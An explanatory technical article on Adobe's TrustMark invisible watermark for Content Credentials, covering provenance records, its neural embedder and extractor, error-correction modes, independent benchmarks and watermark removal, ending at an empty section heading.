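# TrustMark: Adobe's open-source image watermark for Content Credentials

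## Why a provenance record needs a watermark

TrustMark is an invisible watermark for digital images. One neural network hides a short identifier in an image by changing its pixels very slightly, and a second network reads the identifier back. Researchers at Adobe and the University of Surrey published the method in 2023, and Adobe released the software under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. The identifier serves only as a key for looking up a provenance record, an account of who made the image, with what tools, and how people have edited it since.

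Many image files now carry their provenance record inside them, which is more direct than fetching it from a database. But the record is often lost before the image reaches the viewer.

### A photograph that lost its record

*C2PA Investigations* (2025), a talk by the software developer Tim Bray, examines one such record. The programmer Rob Pike photographed a shopping-mall storefront with a Leica M11-P, a camera that can write a signed record into its files. Bray then cropped and sharpened the picture in Adobe Lightroom, which added its own signed record. The record is in the full-size file on Bray's website but missing from the smaller copy that readers see first.

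A smaller copy is a new file, and the record was not copied into it. Pictures posted to social networks lose their records in much the same way, and Bray struggled to find a suitable photograph that still had one.

These records are Content Credentials, the public name for provenance records that follow the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) open standard. A single record, technically called a manifest, has three parts: assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim that ties them together; and a digital signature that seals the whole record (C2PA, 2025). The Leica's assertions included 29 technical values, among them the aperture and the camera body's serial number. Lightroom's assertions listed the crop and the amount of sharpening, and linked the edit to Bray's LinkedIn identity.

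The signature lets software check who vouches for these statements and whether anyone has altered them, but not whether they are true. The Leica recorded a focal length of zero, and it recorded the wrong date because Pike had not set its clock. C2PA states explicitly that Content Credentials do not indicate whether a record is true.

Every manifest must also contain a hard binding, which ties it to one exact file. The binding is a cryptographic hash, a short number that software computes from the file's data. Any change to the data produces a completely different hash, so a viewer's software can recompute the hash to check whether the file has changed since signing. This exposes tampering, but a harmless resize or recompression also breaks the link, even on a platform that leaves the manifest in place.

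Many platforms remove the provenance record from uploaded files. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded the output of ten generative AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, with standard provenance signals in the files. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads as AI content and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. So a platform may label a file on its own page but pass it on without any provenance signals. Bray calls this stripping arguably a good default for privacy on social media. A camera's serial number, for example, helps to establish where a picture came from, but it could also expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous.

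### Two ways to find it again

Suppose a database holds a copy of the manifest. A viewer who has only the small storefront picture cannot use the hard binding to find that copy, because the small file has a different hash. The viewer needs a soft binding, which is an identifier that software can still get from the picture after the file has changed. When a soft binding leads to a stored copy of the manifest, C2PA calls the record a Durable Content Credential. C2PA's specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one, because a link that still works after the file changes cannot prove that the file is unchanged.

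A watermark is one kind of soft binding. It stores an identifier in the image's pixels, and once software has read that identifier, the lookup is exact. However, somebody has to embed the watermark before the image is released, so this method doesn't work for the billions of pictures already in circulation. Embedding the watermark also alters the image.

The other kind is a fingerprint, a compact description that software computes from the image. It adds nothing to the picture, so it works on an existing archive. Collomosse and Parsons (2024), in *To Authenticity, and Beyond!*, describe the fingerprint that Adobe applies to many millions of images a day from Firefly, its image generator. A neural network turns each image into a code. The network learns to give similar codes to resized or degraded copies of one picture, and different codes to copies with editorial changes, so that a doctored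 version is not matched to the original's record. To look up an image, software computes its code and retrieves a shortlist of the nearest codes from the database. A second network then compares the image with each candidate and rejects false matches.

A fingerprint search looks for the nearest match in a database. Each comparison carries a small risk of a wrong match, so the risk grows with the size of the database. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) puts the tolerable rate at one in ten million per comparison or lower for a service with millions of records. Even at that rate, a query against ten million records would return one wrong match on average. Such a strict threshold also makes the search miss more altered copies. At one in ten million, the best fingerprint in the paper's tests recognised 75.5% of altered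 copies, and the best with a licence that allows commercial use recognised 65.0%. C2PA recommends that a person review any record that a fingerprint search returns.

Fingerprints also cannot distinguish an image that has lost its provenance record from one that never had one. A browser that relied on fingerprints alone would have to query a database for every image without metadata on every page. Collomosse and Parsons object to this on grounds of scale and privacy. A watermark avoids most of those queries because the browser can look for it on the user's own machine and contact a database only if it finds one.

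### The three pillars

Collomosse and Parsons, who both work at Adobe, conclude that metadata and the two kinds of soft binding, watermarks and fingerprints, are each insufficient alone. They call them the "three pillars" of provenance and argue that each covers a weakness in the others.

A forger could read the identifier out of Pike's storefront photograph and write it into a faked picture of a riot. A viewer's software would then find the watermark, look up the identifier and retrieve Pike's manifest, which is genuine and properly signed. Without a further check, the fake would appear with Pike's record attached. To prevent this, Collomosse and Parsons store a fingerprint of the original image inside the signed manifest. The software computes the riot picture's fingerprint and finds that it does not match the stored one.

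This arrangement uses the fingerprint for what it does best, comparing one image with one record, so the size of the database no longer matters and an accidental match becomes very unlikely. But an attacker may still be able to force a match. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that forged images to match a chosen fingerprint in PDQ and PhotoDNA, two widely known fingerprinting systems.

The watermark is too small to hold the signed record, or even a signed fingerprint, so about all it can carry is a pointer. Watermark payloads are often a few hundred bits, because a longer message is harder to hide and recover, while a single digital signature of a common type takes 512 bits.

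Independent tests give some support for using the pillars together. When Kazempourradi and colleagues ran watermarks and fingerprints on the same attacked images, the two did not always fail on the same copies. At least one worked on 69% of them, and both failed on the other 31%. The pillars can also interfere with each other. Embedding a watermark changed the ISCC fingerprint, an open international standard, so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their earlier fingerprint. Computing the fingerprint after watermarking would avoid this mismatch. That order also suits C2PA, since the hard binding has to cover the final pixels.

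*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), which compares the same three technologies, reaches a similar but more guarded conclusion. It recommends watermarks as a companion to provenance metadata, and rates the best of them as reliable for information that is not critical to security, such as a pointer to Content Credentials. TrustMark seems best understood as such a pointer. Its identifier helps software find a record, but trust has to come from the signature and the comparison that follow.

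### Neither secret writing nor an AI detector

Anyone may detect and read a TrustMark without a key, because any viewer should be able to trace an image. For this reason, the *TrustMark FAQ* from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led alliance that promotes provenance records, distinguishes TrustMark from steganography, though the two are easy to confuse. Steganography hides messages in images, usually so that only the intended recipient knows about them.

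An open watermark, which anyone may read and write, cannot rely on the shared secret that many watermarking systems use to prevent forgery. Collomosse and Parsons accept this, but add that closed watermarks are in a similar position, since an attacker can run experiments against any decoder that the public can download. Their argument is fair for software that runs in a browser, but weaker for a company that keeps its decoder on its own servers and can limit who queries it and how often.

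TrustMark is also commonly confused with tools that detect AI-generated images. It can watermark any image, including a Leica photograph, a scanned painting, or the output of an image generator. Neither the presence nor the absence of the watermark shows how an image was made.

When an image file has lost its manifest, which holds its provenance record, a TrustMark watermark can still lead to it. C2PA's guidance on soft bindings gives the example of a designer who uses an AI tool to draw a famous monument in a flood for a novel. Somebody posts a screenshot of the picture as news. The screenshot has lost the manifest but kept the watermark, so a reader's browser can use the watermark to retrieve the manifest and flag the picture as AI-generated. The flag is based on the manifest; the same kind of watermark on a holiday photo would lead the browser to a record that the picture was taken with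 a camera.

John Collomosse, who co-authored both the three-pillars argument and TrustMark, prefers provenance to detection. In an interview with Cooper in *Beyond deepfakes*, he argued that software can at best detect the use of AI, never the intent to deceive, and that AI now touches most content in some way. Much visual misinformation consists of a real, unmanipulated picture with a false story. A detector has nothing to find in such a picture, but a record of when and where it was taken could disprove the story, if the record is accurate and the photographer chose to make one.

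### Where TrustMark came from

Tu Bui of the University of Surrey, Shruti Agarwal of Adobe Research and Collomosse, who is affiliated with both, posted the first TrustMark paper as a preprint in November 2023. A revised version appeared in October 2025 at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. It has a new subtitle, and the network that removes the watermark, formerly TrustMark-RM, is now called ReMark.

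Older, hand-designed watermarks could hide a lot of data, for instance in the lowest-order bit of each pixel, but even minor changes to the image destroyed it. From 2018, researchers tried to improve on these methods with learned watermarks, training pairs of neural networks in which one writes the mark and the other reads it. In *TrustMark*, Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse (2023) argued that this work had three gaps.

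Many robust watermarking methods handled only small images of a fixed size, around 200 pixels across, while images in professional creative work are roughly ten times larger. Training also tended to cover only a few kinds of damage, such as JPEG compression, blur and cropping, but images shared online may be damaged in many other ways.

There was still no clean way to replace a mark. A designer may edit and export one picture ten times, and each export needs a new manifest and therefore a new identifier. Writing each mark over the last degrades the picture a little more. Bui and colleagues trained a remover alongside the watermark so that the old mark could be taken out before a new one was added.

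### Measuring a watermark

Watermark research relies on two numbers, which measure how well the message is recovered and how much the watermark changes the image.

Bit accuracy is the share of embedded bits that the decoder reads correctly. Guessing gives 50%, so 50% accuracy means the message is lost. Even a decoder with an independent 96% chance of reading each bit correctly will read all 100 bits of a message correctly less than 2% of the time, and one wrong bit is enough to point to the wrong record or to none. Usable systems therefore reserve some of their bits for error correction.

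The measure for image quality is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels. The starting point is the residual, the pixel-by-pixel difference between the watermarked image and the cover image, which is the image before watermarking. Square each difference, take the average over the whole image, and the result is the mean squared error (MSE). For ordinary images, with brightness values from 0 to 255,

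PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change to the image. *TrustMark* (Bui, Agarwal and Collomosse, 2025) reports a PSNR above 43 dB. At 43 dB, 255²/MSE is 10^4.3, or about 19,950, so the MSE is 65,025 / 19,950, or about 3.26. Its square root gives the typical change to a pixel value, about 1.8 grey levels out of 255.

The scale is logarithmic, and each additional 6 dB halves the typical change. Collomosse and Parsons say creative professionals usually won't accept less than 40 dB, a typical change of about 2.6 grey levels. RoSteALS, an earlier watermark from the same research group, could reach only 33.9 dB, a change of about 5 levels, because it passed the whole image through a network that could not reproduce it exactly.

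PSNR is based on the average error across the whole image, though, so an image can score well and still have a visible watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that watermark residuals often form patterns that show up in flat areas such as a clear sky. The score is also easy to inflate. Confining the same pixel changes to the middle quarter of an image cuts the MSE to a quarter and raises the PSNR by 6 dB, although the marked area looks the same. The Content Authenticity Initiative warns against heavy use of this trick, which has produced scores above 55 dB with the watermark plainly visible in the middle of the image.

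## How TrustMark writes and reads 100 bits

Every TrustMark contains 100 bits, whatever the size of the picture. Suppose a news agency wants to mark a photograph of 4000×3000 pixels. The software shrinks a copy to 256×256 pixels and gives it, with the 100 bits, to a neural network called the embedder. The embedder returns a second small picture that looks the same but carries the bits. The software then enlarges the difference between the two small pictures and adds it to the full-size photograph. To read the mark, another network, the extractor, takes a small copy of the published image and returns 100 bits.

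### The two networks

The embedder first stretches the bits into a grid as large as the picture and stacks this grid on the picture's red, green and blue channels. A convolution layer then mixes the bits with the colours, computing each output value from a 3×3 neighbourhood of input values. The rest of the network works on the bits and picture together, so it can fit the mark to the picture.

The main part of the embedder is a modified MUNIT, a network for translating images from one style to another. Bui and colleagues removed its channel normalisation, doubled its depth and halved its internal width, which left a model half the size.

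MUNIT's output has many channels, which the last part of the embedder converts back into red, green and blue. Other watermarks often do this with a single convolution layer, which loses some fine detail. TrustMark uses several 1×1 convolutions, which combine the channels at each pixel without using neighbouring pixels, so these layers cannot blur the picture. A final function keeps every pixel value between −1 and 1.

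The mark depends on the image. When Bui and colleagues wrote the same bits into a series of test patterns, more complex patterns produced more complex residuals, and diagonal edges caused more artifacts than horizontal or vertical ones.

The extractor is a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image-recognition network, with its last layer changed to give one output per bit. Adobe's Rust implementation, *trustmark 0.2.2*, converts each negative output to a 0 and any other output to a 1. This discards the size of the output, which could serve as a measure of confidence in each bit.

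ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, RegNet and ResNeXt also learned to do the extractor's job, but VGG, GoogLeNet, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet failed. Bui and colleagues observe that all the successful networks have connections that let a signal bypass layers, which may help a very faint signal reach the end. That can't be the full explanation, because ConvNeXt and EfficientNet have such connections too. ConvNeXt does seem to be trainable, since the Content Authenticity Initiative reports that larger ConvNeXt extractors, with files up to three times as big, can gain a few decibels.

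### Training against damage

The two networks train together, with simulated damage applied to each picture after one network marks it and before the other reads it. The picture first goes through a random flip, a resize and a crop. It then goes through two distortions chosen at random from 15, including JPEG compression, several kinds of blur, random noise, and shifts in brightness and colour. These first geometric changes are mild (the crop keeps 244 pixels out of 256), but some of the distortions are severe, because JPEG quality can fall to 40 out of 100 and brightness can halve.

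All 18 operations are differentiable, which is necessary for training the embedder. For every weight in both networks, the training software calculates how a tiny change would affect the final error, then moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. The extractor could learn from real JPEG files because it comes after the damage, but the embedder comes before it, so the software can adjust the embedder only by tracing the effect of a small change through the damage.

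Real JPEG compression rounds numbers, which usually erases tiny changes. The calculated effect of such a change would then be zero, so the embedder could not learn to make a mark that survives compression. Bui and colleagues therefore use a differentiable simulation of JPEG, in which small changes to the input still measurably affect the output.

This robustness lowers image quality. TrustMark reached a PSNR of 53.2 dB when trained without simulated damage, and 40.2 dB when trained with the most severe setting. The typical change to a pixel value rose from about 0.6 to 2.5 grey levels.

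### One loss for two goals

Training minimises a single number, the total loss, which combines both aims:

L_total = α × L_quality + L_recovery

The recovery loss is the binary cross-entropy between the embedded bits and the extractor's answers. It is close to zero when the extractor is confident and right, and grows steeply when it is confident and wrong. The quality loss adds up four measures of how far the marked picture departs from the cover image:

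L_quality = 1.5 L_YUV + L_LPIPS + 1.5 L_FFL + L_GAN

L_YUV is the mean squared error after converting the pixels to YUV, a format with one channel for brightness and two for colour. It is the closest of the four terms to PSNR.

L_LPIPS, a perceptual measure, passes both images through a network trained to recognise images and compares the network's internal responses. Two pictures that look alike to people tend to produce similar responses, even when their pixels differ.

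L_GAN is an adversarial loss. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell marked pictures from originals, while the embedder learns to make marked pictures that the discriminator classifies as originals. If the mark leaves a regular trace, the discriminator can detect it, which raises the embedder's loss, and training then reduces the trace. An extra penalty on the discriminator keeps training stable.

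L_FFL, the focal frequency loss, compares the images after a Fourier transform, which separates a picture into coarse and fine patterns. Image-generating networks often leave artifacts at particular frequencies that are easy to miss in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. The loss gives extra weight to the frequencies that the network reproduces worst.

The factor α sets the weight of image quality relative to recovery. If α started at its final value, the embedder could achieve perfect quality by returning the picture unchanged, which would leave the extractor nothing to learn from. Bui and colleagues therefore train recovery first, in four stages.

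At the start, α is only 0.05, the simulated damage and the adversarial loss are off, and the networks train on the same few pictures repeatedly, with different bits each time. Because only the bits vary, the mark is much easier for the extractor to find. When bit accuracy reaches 90%, the software brings in random pictures from the whole training set. It turns on the simulated damage at 95%. At 98%, it adds the adversarial loss and starts raising α over 10,000 steps, to 20 for the balanced version of TrustMark or 27.5 for the version that favours quality. Quality then has at least 400 times as much weight as it did at the start.

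The early stages are short. A typical run reaches the three thresholds after 500, 600 and 800 steps, all within roughly the first quarter of its first pass through the 100,000 training pictures. The full training takes 150 passes, or 48 hours on one consumer graphics card.

Bui and colleagues tested what the 1×1 layers, the focal frequency loss and the adversarial loss contribute by removing all three from the balanced version. On DIV2K, a set of 900 high-quality photographs, the three additions raised PSNR from 36.3 dB to 40.2 dB, which means the typical pixel change fell from 3.9 grey levels to 2.5. They also raised bit accuracy on damaged copies slightly, from 95.9% to 97.3%.

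The 1×1 layers helped most, raising PSNR by 2.6 dB to 38.9 dB on their own (the paper's text gives 1.6 dB, which does not match its own measurements). The focal frequency loss alone added 1.8 dB, and the adversarial loss alone added 0.7 dB. These gains add up to more than the improvement from using all three together, so their effects partly overlap.

### From 256 pixels to full size

The news agency's photograph has 12 million pixels, about 183 times as many as the embedder can handle. The obvious solution, enlarging the embedder's output to 4000×3000, would produce a hopelessly blurred photograph. TrustMark enlarges only the residual:

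1. Shrink a copy of the photograph to 256×256 pixels, which squeezes it into a square.
2. Run the embedder on this copy with the 100 bits.
3. Subtract the small copy from the embedder's output. What remains is the residual.
4. Enlarge the residual to 4000×3000 pixels.
5. Add it to the original photograph, and clip any pixel value that goes out of range.

The photograph's own detail never passes through the network, so it stays sharp. Only the residual loses resolution, and it has little fine detail. Once enlarged, each of its values covers about 16×12 pixels. As a safeguard, Adobe's *trustmark 0.2.2* limits the residual to between −0.2 and 0.2 before enlarging it, on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1. This caps the change at about 25 grey levels.

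Reading starts with the same reduction. If a website has resized the photograph to 1200×900, the extractor shrinks that copy to a small square too, and the result is almost the same as if it had shrunk the original file. When Bui and colleagues reduced the DIV2K photographs to various sizes, down to 20% of the original, PSNR varied by only 0.02 dB and bit accuracy by about 0.01 percentage points.

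Kazempourradi and colleagues found that TrustMark's residual has larger blobs than the residuals of two rival watermarks, PixelSeal and Video Seal. They found these blobs most noticeable in flat areas of a picture.

Squeezing a very long or narrow picture into a square would distort the mark too much. The software therefore marks only a central square when one side is more than twice as long as the other, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Configuring TrustMark*. In a banner of 1000×200 pixels, the mark occupies the middle 200×200.

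### Strength

The residual also offers a simple way to adjust the mark after training. The software can multiply it by a strength factor λ before adding it to the photograph:

marked image = original + λ × residual

A higher λ makes the mark easier to read but also easier to see. Bui and colleagues consider values from 0.75 to 1.5 reasonable, and users can choose a different value for each picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends 1.5 for pictures intended for print, but warns that this value makes ripples more likely.

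Multiplying the residual by the strength λ multiplies the mean squared error by λ², so PSNR changes by −20 log₁₀ λ. A strength of 1.5 should lower PSNR by 3.5 dB, and a strength of 0.8 should raise it by 1.9 dB. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a drop of 3.2 dB at 1.5 with TrustMark's default model. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's FAQ, strengths of 0.7 to 0.8 can raise PSNR by almost 5 dB. That looks too high, because the formula gives at most 3.1 dB in that range.

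Lowering the strength makes the identifier harder to recover. In the same tests, after moderate JPEG compression, the software recovered the whole identifier from all images at strength 1.5, from 97.6% at 1.0 and from 84.7% at 0.8. These figures are for variant P, the TrustMark model with the faintest mark.

### Four variants

Adobe distributes four separately trained models. B and Q are the balanced and quality versions from the 2023 paper, C is a compact model with a smaller extractor, and P was trained with a much higher weight on the perceptual loss. The released models were trained on licensed Adobe Stock images and the paper's models on Flickr photographs, so the paper's results may not apply exactly to the released models.

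| Variant | Extractor | Extractor file | PSNR, Content Authenticity Initiative | PSNR, Kazempourradi and colleagues | Bit accuracy after JPEG at quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q (default) | ResNet-50 | 45 MB | 43–45 dB | 42.1 dB | 99.9% |
| B | ResNet-50 | 45 MB | 43–45 dB | 41.0 dB | 99.9% |
| C | ResNet-18 | 21 MB | 38–39 dB | 40.0 dB | 99.5% |
| P | ResNet-50 | 45 MB | 48–50 dB | 49.4 dB | 99.0% |

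The accuracy figures also come from Kazempourradi and colleagues, who tested 85 images at strength 1.0. The Content Authenticity Initiative recommends Q for most purposes and P for creative work that needs very high visual quality.

P's lead in PSNR is real but slightly overstated. By default, P marks only the central square of any picture, so a quarter of the 4000×3000 photograph stays untouched, which alone raises the PSNR by about 1.2 dB.

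No variant can read another's watermarks. Each of the four embedder-extractor pairs learned its own way of representing bits during training, and nothing in the training required them to use the same one. To read an unknown image, software must therefore be told which variant to look for or try them one after another.

### What the 100 bits contain

The embedder treats all 100 bits alike, but the agency cannot use all of them for its identifier because some are needed for error correction. A longer mark would leave more room, but when Bui and colleagues increased the length from 32 to 200 bits, PSNR fell by 7.5 dB and bit accuracy by 11%.

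TrustMark protects the identifier with a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. The first part of the 100 bits is the payload. Next come parity bits, which the software calculates from the payload, and the last four are version bits. The payload and the parity bits together always take up 96 bits, and users can choose how to divide them:

| Mode | Payload bits | Parity bits | Flips corrected | Success at a 5% error rate |
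|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCH_SUPER | 40 | 56 | 8 | 95% |
| BCH_5 (default) | 61 | 35 | 5 | 65% |
| BCH_4 | 68 | 28 | 4 | 47% |
| BCH_3 | 75 | 21 | 3 | 29% |

Each correctable flip costs seven parity bits. Even the shortest payload allows 2⁴⁰ different identifiers, or about a trillion.

The code keeps valid strings far apart. In BCH_5, any two valid 96-bit strings differ in at least 11 places. If five or fewer bits flip, the damaged string is still closer to the original than to any other valid string, so the decoder can recover it. If six or more flip, the decoder normally reports a corrupt watermark, though the damaged string may by chance be close enough to a different valid string that the decoder returns that one instead.

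Two of the version bits indicate which of the four modes was used. Bui and colleagues explain in the documentation that the other two are unused. No parity bits protect the version bits, so if Adobe's decoder cannot decode the string in the indicated mode, it tries the other three.

The last column of the table assumes that each bit has a 5% chance of flipping, independently of the others. The probability that a code correcting t flips will succeed is then

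P(success) = Σ C(96, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(96−i), for i from 0 to t

On average, 4.8 of the 96 bits flip. BCH_5 can repair five, barely more than the average, so it fails on about a third of the images. BCH_SUPER can repair eight and fails on one in twenty, but it carries 21 fewer bits of payload than BCH_5.

At 96% bit accuracy, an average of four of the watermark's 100 bits are flipped, and some images have more. If errors are independent, BCH_4 would recover the identifier from about 66% of images at that accuracy. The Content Authenticity Initiative's FAQ says that 96% accuracy "allows for 4 bit flips", which a BCH code can correct, but this treats the average as the maximum.

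In *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images*, Gesny and Giboulot (2026) argue that bit accuracy without error correction is a meaningless measure of watermark performance. They treat each bit as a separate noisy channel and, assuming independent errors, calculate that TrustMark conveys 0.95 bits of information per embedded bit after strong JPEG compression (quality 50). An ideal code could therefore deliver about 95 useful bits out of 100, compared with 61 for BCH_5, although that limit is out of reach for such a short message.

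Errors are concentrated in some images more than others. In the 2023 paper's tests, the quality version averaged 95% bit accuracy on damaged copies, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Independent errors at that rate would give a standard deviation of about 2 points. The spread arises partly because some copies were damaged much more than others and partly because of differences between the pictures themselves.

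Kazempourradi and colleagues provide clearer evidence because they applied the same JPEG compression to every image. Variant P at strength 0.8 kept 97.7% of its bits. If the errors had been independent, BCH_5 would have recovered about 98% of the identifiers, but it recovered only 84.7%. The smallest pictures, at 768×512 pixels, had the worst results, where the mark has fewer pixels for each bit. Bui and colleagues found that cluttered pictures are also harder to mark and read.

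An average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how many identifiers will be recovered. Many pictures come back with no errors and need no correction, while a few have more errors than even BCH_SUPER can correct. Stronger error correction helps only the pictures in between. An agency choosing a mode should test the modes on its own pictures and count recovered identifiers rather than correct bits.

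## What the watermark survives, and how it is removed

The number of identifiers that can be recovered depends on what happens to the pictures between embedding the watermark and reading it. Websites, phones and messaging apps compress, shrink and crop pictures for reasons unrelated to the watermark. An attacker chooses changes meant to remove the watermark while leaving the picture intact. A watermark can withstand nearly all routine processing and still be removed by the first person who tries, so surviving routine processing is weak evidence that it would survive an attack.

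### The 2023 tests

Bui and colleagues tested the first TrustMark models on three collections: CLIC, photographs from an image-compression contest; the 900 DIV2K photographs; and MetFace, faces cropped from works of art. They gave each picture a random watermark, damaged it with random distortions and counted the correct bits. TrustMark kept 95–97% of its bits on all three collections, at a PSNR of 40 to 45 dB. They ran five older methods through the same test, with these results on DIV2K:

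| Method | PSNR | Bit accuracy, undamaged | Bit accuracy, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustMark-Q | 42.4 dB | 100% | 95% |
| TrustMark-B | 40.2 dB | 99% | 97% |
| RoSteALS | 28.0 dB | 99% | 93% |
| RivaGAN | 41.1 dB | 96% | 78% |
| StegaStamp | 35.9 dB | 85% | 70% |
| SSL | 42.7 dB | 70% | 57% |
| dwtDctSvd | 38.0 dB | 99% | 51% |

TrustMark was tested on distortions from the same set used to train it, so the test measured how well it handled familiar kinds of damage. Bui and colleagues reduced this advantage by retraining the competing methods on the same distortions wherever that improved their scores.

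Damage does not account for all of SSL's errors in the test. SSL read undamaged MetFace pictures perfectly but got only 70% of the bits right on undamaged DIV2K pictures. MetFace pictures are square and most photographs are not, so Bui and colleagues conclude that SSL fails when a picture is squeezed into a square, which their own resizing method requires.

RoSteALS, an earlier watermark from the same group, came closest to TrustMark in robustness. When Bui and colleagues trained TrustMark on the harsher distortions from the RoSteALS paper, which include no geometric changes, it led by only one percentage point, 95% to 94%. Its main advantage was image quality, at 38.9 dB against 32.7 dB, which means it changed a typical pixel about half as much.

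Cluttered pictures had the lowest PSNR, probably because the watermark interferes with fine detail. Bui and colleagues considered the extra bit errors too few to matter in practice, since an error-correcting code could repair them. But they ran these tests without one, so they did not measure how many complete identifiers a decoder would recover.

### An independent benchmark

Kazempourradi and colleagues measured it in October 2026, using the released models. They work for a company that makes provenance software but developed none of the watermarks in the comparison. Their 85 pictures were 24 small Kodak photographs, 25 from DIV2K, 28 from CLIC and 8 high-dynamic-range panoramas. They put each one through 14 routine transformations: four levels of JPEG compression, two of WebP compression, two reductions in size, three centred crops, a slight blur, one darkening and one brightening.

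After JPEG compression at quality 75, a common setting on sharing platforms, variants B, Q and C recovered the complete payload from every picture. TrustMark also withstood the stronger compression, resizing, blur and brightness changes tested.

Cropping an image to 70% of each side reduced bit accuracy to 59.8%, far too low for any of TrustMark's error-correction modes. Cropping to 50% reduced it to nearly the level of guessing. The extractor stretches the cropped image to fill its 256×256 square, so a crop to 70% makes every remaining part of the mark 43% wider and taller than it would be without the crop, and pushes most of it out of place.

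The Content Authenticity Initiative claims that TrustMark survives cropping on all four sides with a loss of up to around 20% of the image area. The benchmark indirectly supports this. Variant Q returned the complete payload from 85.2% of copies, averaged over the 14 transformations, close to the 85.7% that would result from perfect recovery on 12 of them and none on the other two. If no payload survived the two larger crops, then it must have been readable in at least nine out of ten pictures after the smallest crop, which keeps 90% of each side and so removes 19% of the area.

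The next crop in the benchmark removes 51% of the area, so the breaking point lies between the two. Many ordinary crops fall in that range, such as cutting a 3:2 photograph to a square, which removes a third of it. The Content Authenticity Initiative says confining the mark to a smaller central region helps it survive platforms that crop, and variant P marks only the central square by default.

Kazempourradi and colleagues also put marked product photographs through 35 harsher transformations and recovered variant Q's payload from 62% of the copies. That figure depends heavily on the choice of transformations, many of which were geometric, so it doesn't show how many copies online are still readable. The watermark survived comparatively well when the picture had noise added, had emoji or text pasted over it, or went through a simulation of being photographed again with another camera. It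 failed when the picture was rotated by as little as 5 degrees, skewed, padded with a border or set in a meme layout.

It also failed on the benchmark's screenshots, which placed the picture inside a larger screen image. This seems to contradict the Content Authenticity Initiative's claim that TrustMark withstands screenshots, but a screenshot trimmed to the picture's edges is little more than a resized copy, which TrustMark handles well. To read the mark from an untrimmed screenshot, software would first have to find the picture within it. Adobe's code includes an optional detector that looks for a rectangle containing a watermark, which could help.

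There is less evidence that TrustMark survives printing. The Content Authenticity Initiative reports success on paper, card and tote bags at strength 1.5, but gives no recovery rates. The closest independent test is the simulated second photograph, which involved no printing.

### TrustMark and PixelSeal

Kazempourradi and colleagues rated PixelSeal, Meta's watermark with the same permissive licence, as the best overall balance for images. It carries 256 bits and has no built-in error correction. They measured visible change with FLIP, which estimates the differences a viewer would notice when flipping between two versions of a picture, with lower scores being better.

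| | TrustMark-Q | TrustMark-P | PixelSeal, strength 0.15 | PixelSeal, strength 0.2 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 42.1 dB | 49.4 dB | 48.3 dB | 45.9 dB |
| FLIP | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| Embedding time per megapixel, GPU | 64 ms | 45 ms | 9 ms | 9 ms |
| Embedding time per megapixel, CPU | 283 ms | 273 ms | 1,104 ms | 1,104 ms |
| Complete payload after JPEG at quality 75 | 100% | 97.6% | 31.8% | 76.5% |
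| Complete payload, average of 14 transformations | 85.2% | 79.4% | 25.4% | 59.0% |

PixelSeal's watermark is clearly less visible than that of TrustMark's default variant, Q, but about as visible as that of variant P. PixelSeal embeds seven times faster than Q on a GPU, while TrustMark is about four times faster on a CPU. Speed should rarely decide which one to use, because even the slower options cost only about a cent and a half per thousand megapixels.

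PixelSeal withstands cropping much better than TrustMark. At strength 0.15, it kept 82.6% of its bits after the crop to 50% of each side, which reduced TrustMark's bit accuracy to chance. About 45 of PixelSeal's 256 bits were still wrong, so recovering an unknown identifier from such a crop would take very strong error correction.

TrustMark's advantage is that it returns complete identifiers. At strength 0.15, PixelSeal kept 98.8% of its bits after JPEG compression, but a single wrong bit makes the payload wrong, and only 31.8% of images had no errors. TrustMark's advantage comes from its BCH error-correcting code, which repaired the few errors in its own mark, rather than from its neural networks. A developer could add error correction to PixelSeal and still have room for an identifier, since TrustMark's default payload is only 61 bits. Until someone does, TrustMark is more practical for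 looking up a record when the reader doesn't already know its identifier.

### Removal as denoising

Bui and colleagues treated the watermark as a kind of noise and its removal as image restoration. They based their remover, TrustMark-RM, on KBNet, a network that restores degraded images.

The remover was trained with TrustMark's embedder and extractor frozen. The embedder added random watermarks to clean pictures, and the remover tried to recover the clean picture from each marked one. Its loss combines the pixel difference from the clean picture, an adversarial loss like TrustMark's own, and the difference between the extractor's responses to the restored and clean pictures. The last term trains the remover to erase the signal as well as the visible traces. Training took about two weeks on a data-centre graphics card, compared with two days on a consumer card for TrustMark itself.

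On DIV2K pictures marked with variant B, the remover reduced bit accuracy to 55.3%, where guessing would give 50%. About 45 of the 100 bits were wrong, and TrustMark's strongest error-correcting code can repair only eight. Bui and colleagues attribute the remaining 5.3 points to the remover also working on a 256×256 copy and scaling up its corrections.

Removing the watermark also brought the image closer to the original. PSNR rose from 40.2 dB to 48.5 dB, so the typical pixel error fell from 2.5 grey levels to about 1.

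Removing an old mark before adding a new one better preserves the picture. Bui and colleagues marked the same pictures up to ten times, with and without removal in between. The newest mark was equally readable either way, because it overrides the older ones. But without removal, the changes from every earlier mark stay in the picture. If those changes were unrelated to one another, ten marks at 40.2 dB each would multiply the mean squared error by ten and lower PSNR to about 30 dB. Under the same assumption, removing each old mark first would leave PSNR at about 36.5 dB. The remover also leaves small errors that add up, and Bui and colleagues found that its benefit shrank with each round.

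A new TrustMark overrides an old one, so anyone with the embedder can destroy an identifier without using the remover. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* reports that re-marking is a general attack, with a second watermark reliably suppressing the first across 96 combinations of datasets and watermarks. The Content Authenticity Initiative, however, says that TrustMark coexists with most other watermarks with a loss of 2–3 dB, though not with itself or with marks from models trained on its code.

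### Attackers with the model

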